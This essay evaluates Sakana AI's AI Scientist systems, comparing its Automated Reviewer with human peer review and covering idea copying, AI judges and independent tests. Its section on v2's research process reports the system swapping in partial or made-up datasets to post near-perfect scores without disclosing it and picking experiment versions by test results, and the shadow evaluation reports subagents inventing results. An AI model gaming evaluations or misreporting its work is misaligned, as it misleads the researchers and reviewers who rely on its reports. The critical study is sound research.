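Three submissions are too few to show how good v2's papers usually are, so the team assessed that with the Automated Reviewer, now running on OpenAI's o4-mini. In the Nature paper, the team describes it as performing "on par with human reviewers".

The human figure comes from an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, whose organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. If the first committee's decisions count as correct, the second accepted 99 of the 206 papers it should have accepted and rejected 462 of the 558 it should have rejected. Averaging the two shares gives the balanced accuracy:

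(99/206 + 462/558) / 2 = (0.481 + 0.828) / 2 ≈ 0.65

The Nature paper gives this as 0.66. The same calculation for the program on 2025 ICLR papers, which o4-mini could not have seen in training, gives (0.83 + 0.48) / 2 ≈ 0.66.

| | People, NeurIPS 2021 | Program, ICLR 2017–2024 | Program, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Wrongly rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
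| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

People and the program have the same average on the 2025 papers but make opposite mistakes, so an editor could not substitute one for the other. If 30 out of 100 papers deserved acceptance, people would accept about 26 papers in total at these rates, including 12 bad ones. The program would accept about 61, including 36 bad ones.

In its March 2026 post, Sakana AI quoted the higher figure of 69%, which comes from papers that may have been in the model's training data. It also emphasised that the Automated Reviewer beats people on F1, a score that combines the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance with the share of deserving papers that were accepted. F1 tends to be higher when more of the papers are good. About 44% of the papers in the 2025 ICLR sample had been accepted, compared with 27% in the NeurIPS sample. A program that accepted everything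 in the ICLR sample would get an F1 of 0.61, which also beats the human score of 0.49. If the Automated Reviewer kept its 2025 error rates on a sample with the NeurIPS acceptance rate, its F1 would fall from 0.67 to about 0.51, and most of its lead over people would disappear.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the two pools differ and that this could explain the F1 result. They had little choice, since ICLR is the only main machine learning conference that releases all its decisions. They also disclose that the accepted ICLR papers were final versions and the rejected ones were original submissions. They expect this to cause only a slight bias, but it probably made the program's task easier, because authors had already polished the papers it was supposed to accept.

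The program's leniency depends heavily on its instructions and underlying model. In a smaller test, telling it to reject when uncertain cut wrong acceptances from 45% to 18% but raised wrong rejections from 15% to 41%, close to the pattern for human reviewers. With GPT-4o in place of o4-mini, it wrongly rejected 88% of good papers, which fits the excess of rejections in Beel and colleagues' small test.

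This matters because Sakana's evidence of progress comes from the same automated reviewer. The company's post reported "a clear scaling law" in which papers score higher when v1 or v2 runs on a newer language model. Equal leniency toward every paper would not produce this trend, so the newer models are probably doing something better. But the reviewer reads the paper and not the code, so it could not have found the 57% overlap, and it may give newer models higher scores for describing faulty experiments more persuasively.

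Sakana has also tested the program almost entirely on papers written by people. For v2's papers, the human verdicts are those on the three workshop submissions. The program first rated all three below its conference standard. After the team adjusted the prompt for a workshop, it rated only the accepted paper above the threshold. Picking one of the three papers at random would have given the same result one time in three.

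The scores for v1 have also changed. The 2026 supplement lists what appears to be the run behind the "Weak Accept" claim, with one paper fewer. The run's mean score is now 2.97 instead of 3.82, and its top score is 4 instead of 6. No v1 paper in the new tables scores above 5.

### Too many papers

The Hacker News commenter who predicted "academic spam" in August 2024 was worried about reviewers' time. Beel and colleagues compared the AI Scientist with SciGen, a program that MIT students wrote in 2005 to generate nonsense computer science papers. A conference accepted one of those papers, which showed that a weak venue can accept a paper containing no research. The AI Scientist makes the problem harder because its papers report real experiments and some of their errors are visible only in the code.

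Idle Words argued that reviewers should not have to put more work into a paper than its authors did. The post blamed the workshop result partly on overloaded reviewers who write careless reviews, and warned that people who just want their names on a publication could submit generated papers in bulk. Bergstrom and West were more concerned about readers, who would have to find good work in "a sea of AI slop".

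By 2026, people close to the experiment were saying similar things. Jeff Clune, one of the AI Scientist's creators, told Scientific American to expect "a lot of slop and garbage" in the very short term, followed by AI systems that do science far better than people. Aaron Schein, an organiser of the workshop, did not think anyone could take away the ability to generate papers. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, thought that AI-written papers would probably "make things much worse".

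Conferences were already under strain. Slides for a NeurIPS event, *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025), list 21,575 valid submissions to the 2025 main track and 20,518 reviewers. At three reviews per paper, each reviewer would write about three. These figures don't show how much of the load is due to AI, let alone to Sakana. Critics and journalists have traced only three submissions to the AI Scientist, all of which Sakana made with permission.

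Ordinary chatbots are a likelier source of bulk submissions than Sakana's program. Bergstrom and West found a medical paper in which the authors had left a chatbot's apology for being "an AI language model". v2 also costs more to use. Clune put the cost of a paper at about $140, while *AI Scientist-v2*, an online guide, estimates $20 to $25 a run. Someone who only wants a longer list of publications can use a chatbot, skip the experiments and pay almost nothing. Sakana's program may have made a flood of papers easier to imagine, but there is little evidence that it has added much to one.

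Venues have responded with rules. Sui said that the main ICLR conference does not allow purely AI-written papers and that authors must disclose how they used AI. He admitted that conferences and journals usually lack reliable ways to detect AI use, so the rules depend mostly on authors' honesty.

Sakana AI itself warned in its launch post that automatic submissions could overload reviewers, and it called for clear labels on AI-generated papers. It watermarks its own and recommends that others do the same. For the workshop, it obtained permission and ethics approval, submitted only three papers to limit the reviewers' workload, and withdrew them to avoid setting a precedent before the field had agreed on rules. In the supplement, Lu and colleagues repeat the warning about peer review and also warn of the risk of unknowingly reusing other people's ideas.

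This was responsible conduct for an experiment, and it answers the charge that Sakana ignored the danger, but it does not bind anyone else who downloads the code. A licence could bind them, but accounts of the licence conflict. Skila AI reports that v2's repository requires every generated paper to disclose its origin in set wording, and the online guide names a custom "AI Scientist Source Code License". The Nature paper, however, lists both v1 and v2 under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no such condition. Even if the stricter licence applies, Sakana could enforce it only after recognising an unlabelled paper as v2's work.

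## Copied ideas and later independent tests, 2025 to 2026

A generated paper can present someone else's method as new without repeating any of their sentences. Sakana's showcased denoising paper may be an example, since Lu and colleagues suspected that any gain came from something like a mixture of experts. If every part of a new method corresponds to a part of an earlier one, the methods are the same, even if the papers share few distinctive words. Ordinary plagiarism software misses this kind of copying because it only looks for matching text.

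v1's novelty check has a similar weakness. It searches with the vocabulary of its own idea and sees only abstracts, which often leave out how a method works, so it can pass a known technique, as it did with micro-batching in Beel's test.

### Fifty documents and a search for their sources

In an earlier study, experts rated language models' research proposals as more novel than people's, but they were not looking for copying. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, had 13 experts read 50 research documents written by language models, presume that each one was plagiarised, and search for the source.

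A document counted as copied if it paraphrased earlier work with a method that matched part by part, or if it borrowed significantly from existing work. The experts placed 12 of the 50 documents (24%) in these two groups, and Gupta and Pruthi checked the cases with the source papers' authors. Another 16 (32%) overlapped partly with earlier work, and only a small fraction were completely original. The copied documents did not acknowledge their sources, and the systems' built-in plagiarism detectors failed to flag them.

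Ten of the 50 documents were AI Scientist papers, all of them v1 examples that Lu and colleagues had published in 2024. The 24% is therefore not a copying rate for v1, and ten papers that Sakana picked itself would not give a good estimate of that rate. People told to presume plagiarism may also overestimate it. Asking the source authors is a useful check, although they have an interest in getting credit.

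### Park's complaint and the team's reply

In January 2025, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the AI researcher Byeongjun Park to warn him that an AI-written manuscript relied on his published methods without citing him. The AI Scientist had produced the manuscript, and it must have been v1, because Sakana did not present v2 until that spring. Park was surprised by how closely the core method resembled his own, but he did not call it plagiarism. Nature reported the case that August in *What counts as plagiarism?*, a feature by the journalist Ananya.

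The AI Scientist team disputed the findings. It told Nature that many of the uncited overlaps were the kind of omission human authors commonly make.

That is a fair answer to the charge of theft, because people often miss related work and a missing citation does not prove that anyone took an idea. In the same feature, the plagiarism researcher Debora Weber-Wulff said that plagiarism of ideas is almost impossible to prove. But Sakana had credited v1 with "discovering novel contributions", and an idea that is already in the literature is not novel. One can also ask a human author whether they had read the earlier paper, whereas it is often impossible to find out whether the paper was in a language model's training data and shaped the idea.

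### Three AI judges

Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, ran v1, v2 and two other systems on the same 15 research proposals. The proposals came from FARS, a commercial research system whose own papers on them served as the reference. Three language models then scored every paper from 1 to 5.

| System | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Cost per paper |
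|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 1.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | $16 |
| v2 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | $26 |
| FARS | 2.14 | 2.47 | 2.47 | Not compared |

Two of the judges gave all 30 Sakana papers the lowest possible score. However, v1 and v2 had each written three papers per proposal, which Ravideshik and Kejriwal had a language model merge into one. A paper merged from three ideas would probably score badly regardless of who wrote the originals. FARS also had the advantage of working on its own proposals, and v1 and v2 ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Because so many scores were at the minimum, the test also can't show whether v2 is better than v1.

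Ravideshik and Kejriwal consider the scores reliable because Gemini's and Claude's rankings of the 75 papers had a correlation of 0.907, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of that correlation comes from both judges ranking FARS above every other system. Among the 15 FARS papers, where the scores do vary, the published numbers give a rank correlation of only about 0.17, which means the judges hardly agreed on which of those papers were best.

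AI judges could agree with one another and still disagree with people. In *Agent Laboratory* (2025), Schmidgall and colleagues compared automated and human reviews of papers written by another research system. Their automated reviewer gave the papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, and human reviewers gave them about 3.8.

### What v2 does behind the paper

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how v2 carries out research rather than how good its papers look. They invented a task that could not have appeared in any model's training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, which is accepted if it satisfies a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

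In one test, they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels. Even a model that has learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score means something has gone wrong. In twenty runs, v2 reported 100% accuracy three times and 97.5% once. In those four runs it had used only part of the data or made up a new dataset, but had not used the test answers. The finished papers sometimes did not mention the change in data. A made-up dataset has no flipped labels, which would explain the perfect scores.

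v2 also leaned towards easy tests. Luo and colleagues offered it 20 datasets and asked it to choose four. When the prompt included the best known score for each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five groups, compared with 18% when the prompt left the scores out.

A more basic problem concerns the way v2 picks the best version of an experiment. Researchers normally choose between versions using training and validation data, and keep the test data for one final check. Luo and colleagues gave v2's selector five versions of a project, then reversed their test scores and left everything else unchanged. They ran 200 trials each way:

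| Test scores shown to v2 | Chose the version ranked best on training and validation data | Chose second | Chose third | Chose fourth | Chose worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82% | 8% | 7.5% | 2.5% | Never |
| Reversed | 31.5% | 1% | 3.5% | 15% | 49% |

When the scores were reversed, v2 chose the version that did worst on everything except the test in about half of cases. A paper produced this way may report a score the method would not achieve on fresh data.

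Luo and colleagues found no sign that v2 deliberately reported whichever measure gave the better result. Given two equally valid accuracy measures, it often reported both, but in 30% to 60% of runs it reported neither. Because v2's usual coding model was no longer available, the researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini instead, which may have affected how often v2 swapped the data.

Reviewers would have trouble seeing any of these flaws. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect such flaws in projects they already knew to be flawed or sound, including some where they had planted the flaws themselves. The model was right 51% of the time, about chance, when given only the paper, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Even with the logs and code, it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. The result supports the proposal by Beel's team that AI systems publish full logs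 of their work.

### The shadow evaluation

By 2026, general-purpose AI agents could run experiments and write papers without a pipeline like Sakana's. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested such agents, not v1 or v2 of the AI Scientist. They distrust peer review as a measure, partly because a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. Instead, they took research questions from two unpublished, human-written NeurIPS submissions, gave each question to an agent, and had researchers who had written those papers grade the result. They call this a shadow evaluation.

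The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 in credits for the language model, and a separate budget for graphics processors. The two questions were how to control the personas that chatbots adopt and how to detect when new data differ too much for a model that works on tables of data to handle.

The persona paper scored 2 out of 6, a "Reject", and the other scored 1, a "Strong Reject".

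The new agents' engineering was far better than v1's. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. v1 could run at most five experiments per idea, and in Beel's test it often could not fix its own code. Subagents, to which the main agent delegated work, invented or misreported results five times. The main agent had instructions to double-check them and caught all five cases before they reached the final draft. In Beel's test, invented or misreported results had often reached v1's manuscripts. The new agents also dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, whereas v1 had claimed a benefit for e-fold cross-validation that could not exist. The new agents had a far larger budget than v1, so better models are only part of the explanation.

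Their scientific judgement was still poor. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it kept to its negative result and argued that no signal inside the model would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and weakening their claims. Both agents left more than half of their language-model credits unspent and wrote papers that exceeded the conference's page limit.

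Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers in mind. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They released the reviews but withheld one of the generated papers and its detailed logs because the human study behind it was still unpublished.

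Cong Lu, one of the AI Scientist's creators, thought the set-up was partly to blame because the agents had too few guardrails, according to Nature's news story on the evaluation, which appeared in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026). Lu thought a more constrained framework, similar to the AI Scientist, would easily fix some of the problems. Kapoor's team was still improving the scaffold (the instructions and tools around the model) and testing better models.

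The objection is plausible for page limits and unspent budgets, since a program can enforce rules on length and spending. Kirgis and colleagues had partly anticipated it by repeating one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's coding agent. That agent did find real-world data for its tests, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again produced a weak negative result. However, Codex is another general-purpose tool, so the rerun did not test Lu's suggestion. A test would require giving the same questions to a pipeline like v2 running on a current model.

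### The Agentic Scientist

Sakana built its next system around coding agents but kept a tight structure. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes how one agent writes a hypothesis, a plan, and a list of conditions that a valid test must meet, and another agent runs the test. Later steps add comparisons that change one thing at a time, and an auditing agent checks the generated paper's claims against the data. When the system drafts its own task, it also checks that the search and the final evaluation use separate data, which addresses the selection problem that Luo and colleagues found in v2.

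Outside reviewers have judged one paper made with the system, and people did much of the work on it. The paper extends Error Diffusion, which trains neural networks without backpropagation, the usual method for calculating how to adjust each connection. Sakana's researchers chose the topic and benchmarks and wrote the first conditions, including a ban on disguised backpropagation. A development version of the system extended the method from two categories to many and reached 96.7% accuracy on handwritten digits. The researchers then moved its best code to a new setting, in which a program learns by trial and error.

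They also checked the code, results and references before submission. They changed a claim that the method "significantly exceeds" a standard one to say that the two were on par. They removed citations that did not support the text and added some that the system had missed. One of the additions was the original work on Error Diffusion, the method the system was extending. That work survives only on an archived web page.

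Before submission, the researchers inserted 664 words and deleted 405 in a draft of about 3,800 words. The reviewers at ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject, and the conference accepted the paper as a talk. The researchers then made larger changes in response to the reviews.

In August 2024, Sakana announced "fully automatic scientific discovery". In March 2026, Jeff Clune told Scientific American that "the AI gets to be the scientist". Lange and colleagues write that the ALIFE paper was the work of "human researchers using The Agentic Scientist as a tool", and that those researchers remain responsible for its claims. This description is much more accurate because people steered and corrected the paper, which also makes it weak evidence of what the system can do alone.

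Lange and colleagues also let the system work by itself on several machine learning problems. In one artificial task, a language model had to retrieve a fact from a long document split into chunks. The system found that choosing chunks according to the question raised accuracy to 98%, while approaches that ignored the question reached at most 52%. That improvement is measurable whatever the quality of the paper about it. For the papers from the autonomous runs, Lange and colleagues report only scores from the Automated Reviewer, which they call a proxy and not proof that the science is correct.

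### How far the 2024 results still apply

The failure rates that Beel's team measured on v1 no longer describe what AI can do, because current agents can fix most of the coding errors that stopped v1 and can write their own starting code. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* also reports a strong positive correlation between the computing used for each paper and its score, although that score again comes from the Automated Reviewer.

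The findings about copying are harder to apply to newer models, because Gupta and Pruthi examined the output of older ones. A newer model may draw on more of the literature without being any more likely to cite it. The omitted Error Diffusion reference shows that the problem has not disappeared.

The shadow evaluation gives little sign that agents have overcome v1's weaknesses in judgement, but it covers only two papers, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with more papers and stronger models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.
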